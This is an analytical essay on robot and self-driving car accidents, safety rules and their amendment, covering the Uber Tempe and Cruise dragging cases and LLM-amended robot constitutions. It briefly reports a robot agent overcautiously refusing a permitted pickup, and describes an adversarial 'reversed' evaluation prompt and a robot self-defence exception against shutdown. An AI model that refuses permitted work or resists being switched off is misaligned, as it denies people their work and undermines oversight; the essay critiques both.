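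CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) called this the first documented robot death in the United States, based on the information NIOSH had. But Williams had died in the same state five years earlier, and newspapers had reported the jury's verdict in 1983. Later sources, including Layne, date the first death to 1979. The investigators may not have known about Williams, or may not have counted an automated cart as a robot. Sanderson and colleagues themselves asked for a common definition of "robot" so that agencies could count injuries accurately. Without one, a company can fail to learn from an accident at another company.

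Sanderson and colleagues also compared the operator's death with four in Japan. They wrote that all five victims had experience and training, went in to fix a problem and violated a safety measure, and that the robots struck them from behind and crushed them against other equipment. One of the Japanese cases doesn't fit this pattern well. A colleague started a welding robot while the victim was still inside, so the victim's only mistake may have been trusting that it would stay off. A lockout would have protected him by preventing his colleague from starting the robot.

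### How work wears a rule down

Suppose a robot jams six times in a shift. A lockout takes five minutes each time, and reaching in with the power on takes thirty seconds, so following the rule takes 27 minutes longer per shift. Suppose also that each shortcut carries a one in ten million chance of death. With 250 shifts a year, workers at this robot clear 1,500 jams, and if they never use the lockout, they can expect one death in about 6,700 years. The shortcut will therefore seem safe to them, but in an industry with 10,000 such robots, it would kill about three people every two years.

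The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this drift in 1997. Pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday practice towards the limit of what is safe, and people often cannot see that limit until someone crosses it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process in NASA's decisions before the Challenger disaster of 1986. Engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals because earlier flights with such damage had returned safely. She called this the normalization of deviance.

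To save the workers' 27 minutes, the plant could fit a switch that makes the lockout quicker, let workers clear jams from outside the fence, or buy a robot that jams less. Rewording the lockout rule would not save that time. When Japan had about 90,000 robots, Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues at the country's occupational safety institute observed in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* that robots were not reliable enough and that people still had many manual jobs to do around them, including troubleshooting. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) later found that the most common cause of Japanese robot accidents was people entering the working area for maintenance and inspection.

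Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, offers a way to look for such causes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which treats accidents as failures of control. A safe system stays within certain limits, and whoever enforces a limit needs a means of acting, feedback about what is happening and a correct understanding of the process. At the die-casting company, the limit was that nobody should be near a moving robot. The rail enforced this poorly because a person could walk round the end. Feedback was poor because nobody could see the robot from the next machine. The operator and his colleagues also misunderstood the danger, since none of them seems to have noticed that the back of the robot could crush someone against the pole. Finding a more obedient operator would have left all three problems in place.

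The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Such systems will occasionally have serious accidents even if everyone follows the rules, and extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding new interactions. The pole in Michigan is a small example of a safety device that created a hazard. But Perrow's theory doesn't excuse the company, because one robot and one pole are not a complex system. Someone could have found the danger by watching the robot turn and measuring the gap. A driverless car in traffic is much closer to the systems Perrow described.

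### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but, according to Smart Cities Dive, was not programmed to react to jaywalkers. It changed its classification of her several times, could not predict her path, and detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

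At about 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second, a car covers 112 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 24 in 1.2 seconds. If it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second every second, it needs

20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

to stop. The car therefore had ample room when it first detected Herzberg, and too little when it recognised the danger.

Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. She was watching a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, named her inattention as the probable cause in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). But it also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and lacking measures against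 the inattention that sets in when people monitor an automated system. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture at Uber.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian. The unit that ran the tests also had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The rule to watch the road had stayed the same, but Uber had made it harder to follow and made violations harder to notice.

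Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The duty not to hit pedestrians did not need rewording, but the old software also contained a false rule, that pedestrians do not cross outside crosswalks. A factory can keep its rule and retrain its staff, but getting a robot to follow a written rule better often means rewriting the rules in its code.

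### When "human error" excuses a bad design

Arizona prosecutors charged the operator with a crime but did not charge Uber. "Human error" is a convenient explanation for a company, because the company can dismiss one employee and leave the machine unchanged. In 1985 the International Labour Organization said that human error caused most robot accidents and that workers could avoid them by being more aware of the risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. It cited a 1981 accident in Japan as an example. But in the same statement it asked designers to build in protection for people who stray into a robot's area, which makes sense only if people will keep making such errors.

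Two years later, a Japanese official reported that industrial robots had killed ten people in nine years. Six of them died when a robot made an unexpected movement, such as turning left instead of right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*. Even an alert worker could not predict such a movement. The lockout rule would prevent it by cutting the robot's power, but only if the job can be done with the power off.

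A death at an American water-bottling company in 2015 is harder to blame on the victim. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a driverless forklift that stopped and sounded an alarm when its sensors detected an obstruction. It restarted by itself once someone removed the obstruction, unless they had first set the emergency stop. Investigators believe a 45-year-old warehouse worker pulled away a piece of plastic without setting the stop. He was probably under the raised forks, outside the sensor's path, and they came down on him.

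Following the manufacturer's rule would have saved him. But the forklift's design meant that anyone who forgot the rule while doing an ordinary job could die. The investigators recommended that employers add the manufacturer's requirements to written procedures, train workers in the hazards, and check that workers comply. A manufacturer could do more by making the forklift restart only when someone presses a button at a safe distance. If a worker forgot to press it, the forklift would stay still, delaying work but injuring nobody.

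A victim may not have broken any rule. In *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*, Khoury describes a lawsuit over the death of Wanda Holbrook, who was inspecting one section of a production line when a robot struck her in the head. Her widower alleged that the robot should never have been able to reach the area where she was working. If so, more care on her part might not have prevented her death.

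### When a rule that people keep breaking is a bad rule

Suppose everyone killed while clearing jams at a group of factories had skipped the lockout. This could mean that a few careless workers skip it at one jam in ten, and that training or discipline might stop them. It could also mean that almost everyone skips it at nine jams in ten, in which case discipline would probably teach workers to hide it. An investigator can't tell which is true from accident reports, because they cover only the jams that hurt someone. The investigator has to watch ordinary shifts, or test whether another competent worker follows the rule when given the same jam, tools and production target.

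Some rules are impossible to follow because they forbid part of the job. The CDC report cites surveys of non-fatal robot injuries in which unauthorised entry accounted for only 11.2 percent of cases in Japan and 5.1 percent in Sweden. The largest share happened while people were programming or repairing robots, which many of them had to do from inside the robot's area. NIOSH therefore advised that operators should never be inside while a robot is operational, but allowed programmers in if the robot moved slowly. The rule itself needed this exception, because many programmers could not have done their work while obeying a total ban. Sanderson and colleagues pointed out that no experiment had yet established how slow was safe.

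Fences also have limits, as Urada's death showed. Sanderson and colleagues reported that some European countries were using less guarding to avoid giving workers a false sense of security. A plant that wants people to stay outside the fence has to install the guards that ISO 10218 requires and also give workers a way to do their work from outside.

If workers have to wipe a sensor every hour and each wipe requires a five-minute lockout, they will soon start reaching in while the robot is moving. The plant can keep the rule and move the sensor outside the fence, or it can amend the rule to allow wiping while a monitored stop holds the robot still, provided engineers have shown that the stop fails rarely enough. The workers' habit is good evidence that following the old rule takes too much time, but weak evidence that reaching in is safe. If one attempt in ten million is fatal, they could reach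 in for their whole careers without seeing anyone hurt.

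## Whether a rare failure could have been foreseen: the San Francisco robotaxi dragging of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco injured a woman by dragging her 20 feet along the street. The car was following a safety rule for clearing the road after a minor crash, but its software had wrongly determined that the rule applied. This differs from the cases of the workers who reached into moving robots, who knew the safety rule and broke it.

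This accident is documented in more detail than most robot accidents. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timings scattered through these reports into a single sequence.

### Seventeen seconds on Fifth Street

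At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car, with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light in the lane nearest the kerb. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the intersection towards a crosswalk on the far side.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman steps into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
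| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan | Rising |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
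| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs | 0 |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car gained 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing in front of it, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but speeding up left the car less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman thinks the car may also have broken California law, which requires drivers to take due care near a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

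The software then missed a second warning. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, it predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for possible collisions between other road users, so it did not slow the car. Within a second of the impact it lost track of her, and after that it recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently.

Investigators and commentators disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's crash, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise went further in its own summary, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman, using Exponent's stopping distances, argues that the car could barely have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered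 its lane.

A rough calculation supports Koopman. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 4.8 metres to stop. The pedestrian was 6.6 metres away, so the brakes had to take hold within about 0.2 seconds. No human could have reacted that fast, and the software took half a second just to send the command. But when the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it would strike her. Even with the same half-second delay, it could have stopped in about 9 metres. To do so, it needed to treat a crash in the next lane as a danger to itself, more than it needed quick reflexes. A former industry executive told Luu, a blogger who published detailed notes on the investigation, that most people who noticed such a crash would have stopped.

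### A safety rule applied by mistake

The dragging had a different cause. When an automated vehicle cannot continue safely, it is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by parking at the roadside. Koopman points out that the engineering society SAE, which defines the term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the stop doesn't have to be the least dangerous option available, and reducing the risk of another crash doesn't protect someone already under the car.

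According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put after a collision. The choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. A frontal collision with a pedestrian called for an emergency stop. After a less serious side impact, the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there. On 2 October the software got two facts wrong:

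| Question | The software's answer | Correct answer | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the car hit her? | On its side | On its front | Make an emergency stop and stay there |
| Was it already in the outermost lane? | No | Yes | Stay there |

The first error came from how the software located an impact. It used the tracking data from just before the collision, but the woman was so close and so low that the car's body hid most of her from its laser sensors. They detected only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The second error came from a map that mislabelled the edge of the lane. Exponent called the first error the root cause and the second a contributing factor.

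Better recognition of pedestrians would not have corrected either error. After a collision, the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it already had the right response available for her, but it misjudged where she was.

The rule was reasonable, since a human driver who has scraped another car will usually pull over too. But a human would first find out what the car had hit, whereas the software started moving after a twentieth of a second. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. The car finally stopped because one wheel was spinning against her body, which the software misclassified as a fault in the wheel or its sensor. Without that second error, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

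### Did complaints about blocked lanes shape the rule?

Cruise's cars had been getting stuck in traffic for months, and Koopman suggests that the company "possibly" programmed the immediate pull-over in response to public criticism. If so, a change meant to fix frequent, minor failures contributed to a rare and severe one.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Smart Cities Dive reported that complaints about stranded cars and interference with emergency vehicles began almost as soon as the service launched in summer 2022. In its recall report, Cruise said the post-collision manoeuvre was meant to limit safety risks and "other disruption". In a blog post that it later deleted, the company said the car had pulled over to avoid causing further road safety issues.

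The dates fit the conjecture less well. Cruise's recall covered software going back to October 2021, so the faulty subsystem existed before the criticism that supposedly produced it. Criticism might still have led Cruise to make its cars pull over faster or more often, or discouraged engineers from adding a pause. The conjecture remains unproved, because Cruise published Exponent's analysis with many passages blacked out, and the only reason for the design in the readable parts is reaching a minimal risk condition.

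The pressure that Koopman describes is real in any case. A blocked lane annoys dozens of drivers, who complain the same day, while a rule that moves cars out of the way too readily may injure nobody for years. The rule's designers will therefore hear almost entirely about cars that were too slow to move.

### An "insane hypothetical"

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer refused because they thought the evidence too weak to outweigh the cars' overall safety record. By the company's count, this was the first time its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Vogt reportedly called it an "edge case", meaning a situation at the margin of what designers plan for. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *California DMV Pumps the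 Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* used the phrase "extremely rare event". When state officials asked whether the car should have anticipated the Nissan's crash, two Cruise employees agreed in private messages that the question was an "insane hypothetical".

Koopman replies that it is "quite foreseeable" for a car to hit a pedestrian and throw her into another lane. The car can slow down when a crash beside it looks likely, so designers don't have to predict where she will land. He also denies that rarity makes a severe risk acceptable. Every fatal crash is rare per mile driven, so a company that accepted rarity as an excuse would excuse nearly all of them.

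Cruise and Koopman are partly talking about different events. The exact sequence, with a hit-and-run driver, a raised leg and a mislabelled map, was extremely unlikely. But a car can end up on top of someone in many other ways, such as when a pedestrian slips under the bumper or a cyclist falls. If there are a hundred such sequences and each happens once in a billion miles, one of them will happen every 10 million miles on average. To write a safe rule for what a car does after a crash, an engineer only has to foresee that someone may be underneath.

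Cruise later spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations, and concluded that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5 and 39 percent, so the good record that Vogt relied on was very weak evidence that the pull-over rule was safe. At the same rates, a fleet as busy as Waymo's in early 2026 would average between one and nine of these collisions in six months.

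Cruise's engineers knew what to look for after the October 2023 crash, but finding the fault before anyone was hurt would have been harder. Koopman proposes hazard analysis, in which engineers start from the possible injury instead of the sequence of events that leads to it. Anyone listing how a car could hurt people by moving after a crash would probably think of a person trapped beneath it. It is not publicly known whether Cruise had listed this risk and accepted it or had never listed it.

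### The suspension, the recall and the end of Cruise

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The company briefed federal, state and city officials that day and planned to let the video "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. They also left it out of the first two written reports to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that the staff had set out to deceive anyone.

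The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds: the car's second movement indicated that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and the company had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing that movement. Officials insisted that the video they saw had ended at the first stop, but Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had played the whole video or tried to. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

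According to Koopman, the officials were arguably reacting more to feeling duped by Cruise than to the crash. The suspension is therefore poor evidence of how a regulator would treat a rare severe failure that a company reported candidly.

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, more than three weeks after the crash. If the cars drove half a million miles in that time, Cruise's own estimate implies at most a 5 percent chance of another such collision. But Vogt did not have that estimate when he decided to keep them running. He could also have kept the fleet running but had every car stay where it was after a collision until the engineers had a fix.

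In November the company recalled 950 driving systems. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) states that additional movement "can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash". Cruise updated the subsystem that detects a collision and selects the response, and reported, without explaining how, that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. The new software may have become better at telling a frontal impact from a side impact, in which case Cruise kept its rule and improved how the car followed it. Or the software may have become less likely to move after any impact, which would mean Cruise had changed the rule.

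The recall did not cover the car's behaviour before the crash, such as speeding up towards someone in a crosswalk. NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

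Soon after the crash, Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

### A better rule and three tests

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. He adds that it should not move until the position of every pedestrian is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. A drafter could turn this into a short rule:

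> After any collision that may have involved a person, the car stays still until a human confirms that it can move safely.

This rule would have applied on 2 October, because the software had already assumed that the object in front of the car might be a person. Neither the side-impact error nor the map error would have mattered. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so the car would have blocked the lane for only about three seconds longer while it waited for someone to look.

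The rule needs to define "confirms" more precisely. One of the remote workers had seen the woman land on the car's bonnet, yet the remote team apparently reported the crash as a minor collision. A worker in a hurry to clear the lane might have released the car with her still underneath. The rule should therefore require the worker to account for everyone who was near the car before the crash. If the cameras cannot show where someone went, the car should stay where it is until a person on the street has looked.

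If the battery catches fire after the collision, passengers need to get out, so the rule should also make the car unlock its doors. A human should still decide whether to move the car, even when a sensor detects smoke, because many alarms could be false. Suppose that one collision in 1,000 starts a fire, and that the sensor detects every fire but also gives a false alarm after one in 100 of the other collisions. In 100,000 collisions, there would be 100 real fires and 999 false alarms. If cars drove clear at every alarm, about ten of every eleven that moved would not be burning, and some might have a person underneath. The drawback of waiting for a human decision is that a person trapped under a burning car may not have time.

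A rule that keeps a robotaxi still after a collision could delay an ambulance, and San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis in their way. Most of those cars had not hit anybody, so the rule would not have applied to them. After a collision that may have involved a person, the ambulance crew can look under the car and report to the remote staff. Crews on Fifth Street used the car's voice link to talk to the remote staff, although they wanted the car kept still so that they could free the woman. The rule should let people at the scene confirm that nobody is under the car, and they need a way to release the brakes and push it aside.

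If the crash cuts the car's connection, for example by breaking its antenna, no remote worker can confirm that nobody is underneath. The car should stay still with its warning lights on until someone at the scene has checked, because waiting two minutes before pulling over would not show that the space under the car is clear. It should also have a separate means of calling the emergency services. Neither the car nor Cruise appears to have called them on 2 October, and a bystander did so about two minutes after the crash. This rule applies only to cars that have just hit something, so a city-wide network failure would not fill the streets with stationary cars.

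With these changes, the rule reads:

> After any collision that may have involved a person, the car stays still, unlocks its doors and calls the emergency services. It moves only when a human, at the scene or remotely, has accounted for everyone who was near it. If no human can be reached, it stays still.

The rule works only if the car detects that it has hit something. It is also better suited to slow streets than to fast roads. The speed limit on Fifth Street was 25 mph, so drivers coming up behind had a good chance of stopping. On a dark freeway, a lorry could hit the stationary car and push it over the person the rule is meant to protect.

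## Whether adding exceptions makes a rule better

The rule for a car that has hit someone grew from one sentence to three as drafters changed it to account for burning batteries, ambulance crews and broken antennas. Dark freeways seem to justify another change, such as "on a freeway, the car may pull over", but a car using that exception could drag a person trapped beneath it, which is the injury the rule exists to prevent. A drafter can nearly always write an exception that would have saved the last victim, but it improves the rule only if it does more good than harm across all the other cases the rule governs.

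### Rules that cover too much or too little

A rule is a generalisation that serves a purpose. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains how a rule can apply to cases outside its purpose and miss cases within it. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits reckless adults. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but does not keep out a pig.

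Schauer notes that exempting a guide dog from a "no dogs" rule seems a smaller step than extending the rule to a pig, since the owner may have left pigs out on purpose. He adds that this depends on which mistakes are worse. When a rule protects people from robots, narrowing it is usually the more dangerous correction, because every exception removes some protection. The shortened First Law in "Little Lost Robot" is an example.

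According to Schauer, a true rule gives people a reason to follow it even when doing so doesn't serve the rule's purpose. Someone who follows a rule only when it serves its purpose is using it as a rule of thumb. An exception such as "unless following this rule would do more harm" therefore turns a rule into a rule of thumb, and whoever applies it has to judge each case individually.

Drafters sometimes have good reason to keep a rule that covers too much. In one of Schauer's examples, someone believes that torture is wrong unless the victim is a torturer, but bans all torture so that people comply better with the part that matters. The rule for cars after a collision is also too broad for its purpose, since most collisions leave nobody underneath. Suppose a drafter adds "unless the software finds that nobody is under the car". As written, this exception fits the purpose perfectly, but the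 software can be wrong. If it is right 95 percent of the time and someone is trapped in ten of every 1,000 collisions, then over 2,000 collisions the car clears the lane after about 1,900 harmless ones and drags one person.

### When a precise rule is worth writing

Instead of adding exceptions, a drafter could replace the rule with an open-ended norm, which lawyers call a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and "ensure safe driving" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards usually cost more to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for courts judging them afterwards. People are also more likely to do what the law wants if they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act.

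After a delivery robot broke a visitor's hip, the hospital could choose among three amendments:

| Where the robot must stay below 1 metre per second | Visitor at another door | Child behind a parked bed | Locked cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within three metres of the door where the accident happened | No protection | No protection | No delay |
| Within three metres of any door | Slows down | No protection | Slows down needlessly |
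| Wherever someone could step out unseen | Slows down, if it recognises the danger | Slows down, if it recognises the danger | No delay, if it knows the door is locked |

All three would have slowed the robot before the accident. The first two are rules that a technician can check with a tape measure. The third is closer to a standard and fits its purpose best, but only if the robot judges well.

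Kaplow's comparison suggests that a precise rule is worth the expense when it is used often enough. Suppose engineers need €50,000 to write and test the rule about doors, and letting the robots judge each door instead costs €0.10 more per door in computing and staff time. The rule pays for itself after 500,000 doors, or 50 days if the robots pass 10,000 doors a day. A rule for something that happens twice a year, such as a fire on the ward, would take 250 years to recover the same cost even if it saved €100 each time.

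On these figures, drafters should write precise rules for common events and leave rare ones to a standard. This advice fits rare severe failures poorly, because the harm from a wrong decision far outweighs the effort of deciding, and a robot may have less than a second to interpret the standard. But nobody can write a separate rule for every rare event. A simple default that works in many of them, such as staying still after a collision, is often the best available compromise.

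Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether it settles cases in advance. "Minimise harm, taking into account age, distance and urgency" is longer than "minimise harm", but the robot still has to decide what to do in each case. An amendment can therefore make a rule longer without making it more precise.

### A model that amends the rules

Sermanet and colleagues, who tested robot constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, also automated the writing of exceptions. A language model invents a case in which following a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to handle that case, and then looks for another. It should stop when it can't find one. Asimov's First Law, for example, would stop a surgical robot from cutting a patient, so the model added the idea of minimising harm.

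The table shows how well several constitutions agreed with human judgements before and after amendment. In the reversed setting, a prompt tells the model that its sense of good and bad is upside down. The last column averages the two settings.

| Constitution | Rounds of amendment | Characters | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Laws | 0 | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
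| Three Laws | 1 | 650 | 83.0% | 56.5% | 69.7% |
| Three Laws | 10 | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from images | 0 | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 rules from images | 5 | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 32 rules from science fiction | 2 | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 32 rules from science fiction | 5 | 34,367 | 84.8% | 71.3% | 78.1% |
| 128 rules from images | 0 | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
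| 128 rules from images | 1 | 25,856 | 80.6% | 64.4% | 72.5% |
| 128 rules from images | 10 | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Amendment improved the 32 rules generated from images but made the Three Laws worse. One plausible reason is that the generated rules started out too narrow. Sermanet and colleagues observed that amendment made such rules more general, whereas the Three Laws were already very general. Qualifying "may not injure" with "minimise harm" leaves more to the model's judgement, which would explain why amendment hurt the Three Laws about three times as much in the reversed setting as in the normal one. More rounds of amendment did not reliably help. The science fiction rules were better after two rounds than after five, and the 128 rules got worse before they improved.

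The process also relies on one model to generate cases, so it will not amend the rule to cover a case that the model cannot generate. Schauer makes a similar point about rules written by people, which may seem to fit their purpose perfectly until something happens that nobody could have imagined.

### What the scores can show

Guessing would score about 50 percent, so even the lowest average in the table is well above chance. But the labelled cases are mostly scenes and dilemmas that a model invented, and the tested model is old. The test did not measure injuries that robots caused or prevented, so the score cannot show whether an amended constitution would make a home safer.

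Most of the longest constitution's advantage comes from the reversed setting, where it beat the unamended Three Laws by 15.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 in the normal setting. A constitution consisting only of the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3 percent in the normal setting, about sixteen answers behind the longest one. The long text may still be worth having if an attacker might corrupt the model, but it adds little to a model that already has good judgement.

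On the scenarios based on hospital injury reports, which are closer to real accidents, an unamended constitution of six rules did best, with 94.7 percent. The best amended constitution in that comparison scored 92.3 percent, about four answers behind. In a test with seven dangerous driving commands, however, amending Asimov's laws, including the Zeroth, raised the number of commands the model caught from five to seven. The model also caught all seven with no constitution when the researchers asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real.

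Sermanet and colleagues kept the test questions separate from the material they used to write the rules, which prevents the most obvious way of fitting the rules to the test. However, they compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, and the top score among so many is usually partly luck. With the benchmark's 1,140 human labels, chance can easily move a score by a point. If 339 equally good constitutions each had independent luck of that size, the luckiest would score about three points too high. Luck could therefore explain the two-point gap between the 300,000-character constitution and the much shorter science fiction rules, but not the rise from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

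### Rules that overlap or conflict

Amendments add text, so a growing constitution also needs a way to leave rules out. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) describe one in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a model recall 824 works, mostly science fiction, and generate more than 13,000 rules from the decisions that robots and AIs make in them. To build a constitution, the model goes through the rules one at a time. It rejects any rule that has ethical problems, and if a rule overlaps with one already in the constitution, it keeps the more important of the two.

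While building a constitution of 128 rules, the model rejected 1,446 candidates for overlapping and 579 for ethical problems, and accepted only about 6 percent. One rule, from the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", forbids violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". A phrase about robot self-defence was rightly deleted during the drafting of the British principles, because a robot with this exception could injure someone trying to switch it off.

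The merging step compares rules only in pairs, so it can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a hospital robot must stay a metre away from people, keep off the walls and never stop while carrying medicine. If a visitor stands in the middle of a narrow corridor, the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three. A constitution of 128 rules contains 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three, too many to check by hand.

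Merging alone did not clearly improve the rules. On the ASIMOV benchmark, 128 randomly chosen image-based rules averaged 77.9 percent, while 128 merged rules averaged 74.5 percent. The merged rules scored higher than the randomly chosen ones only after several rounds of amendment.

### Rules from a robot's own collisions

Robots can also derive rules from real accidents. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent writes, tests and revises programs that control a robot. After a wheeled robot turned on the spot and swung its rear into a cabinet, the agent began checking the whole area that each movement of the base would sweep through. When a robot arm in an unusual posture hit a camera with its elbow, the agent restricted the arm to natural postures that kept it away from the cameras.

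The first rule is better than the second because it identifies how the collision happened, so it also protects chairs, walls and people's shins. A ban on unusual postures may rule out many safe movements while allowing some dangerous ones. The second incident also made the agent more cautious. When someone later put a banana in front of the same camera, the agent refused to pick it up because the forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the camera. It asked for the banana to be moved, which delayed the operator by a few seconds. A similar refusal to bring someone's heart pills could do much more harm.

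These incidents show that an agent can turn a collision into a rule and apply it later, but they don't show how many collisions such rules prevent. The agent also learned by hitting things, which is acceptable when it hits a cabinet but not when it could hit a toddler. A manufacturer using this method for home robots would first have to let the robot make its mistakes in a laboratory or simulator.

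### Fitting the last accident too closely

Statisticians call a related mistake overfitting. Suppose an analyst plots ten robot accidents by speed and severity. A straight line will narrowly miss most of the points, but a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all of them. The curve fits the peculiarities of those ten accidents along with any real pattern, so it will usually predict the severity of an eleventh accident less accurately than the line. Each exception in a rule is like another adjustable number, so a rule with one exception for every past accident would have prevented all of them but might not prevent any others.

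Huang and colleagues report an example of this among robots. X-VLA, a model trained on human demonstrations, completed 98.1 percent of a set of simulated tasks, but only 0.8 percent when objects swapped places. Programs written by Huang and colleagues' agent locate every object afresh, and their success rate fell less, from 98.5 to 76.0 percent. An amendment that covers only the door where the visitor fell would fail like X-VLA, because it records where the accident happened instead of how it happened.

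A drafter who has just studied one accident is especially likely to make this mistake. *The Trouble with Cases* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2011) argues that people who make policy after a memorable event tend to assume future cases will resemble it. The best speed limit takes into account the whole range of drivers, not just the worst or the best. The paper accepts that strict regulation of ordinary cases is sometimes the only way to control a rare and serious danger. The hospital could therefore reasonably slow its robots at every door, as long as it knows that most of those doors will stay shut.

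### Testing an amendment before adopting it

The first test of an amended rule is how it would have handled past cases, including those that went well. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, Schauer warns that an atypical case can distort the general rule a judge makes while deciding it. Sherwin replied that judges broaden their view by consulting earlier decisions and comparing the facts. Engineers can do the same with a robot's logs. Huang and colleagues' agent, for example, changed a program for finding hidden objects and checked the new code against old sensor records before using it.

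Drafters can guard against overfitting by writing the amendment without looking at some of the cases, then testing it on those. Severe failures are too rare to provide many test cases, so most will have to be near misses. If the amended rule gives the right answer in 20 out of 20 unseen cases, it could still be wrong in up to about 14 percent of similar ones, at 95 percent confidence.

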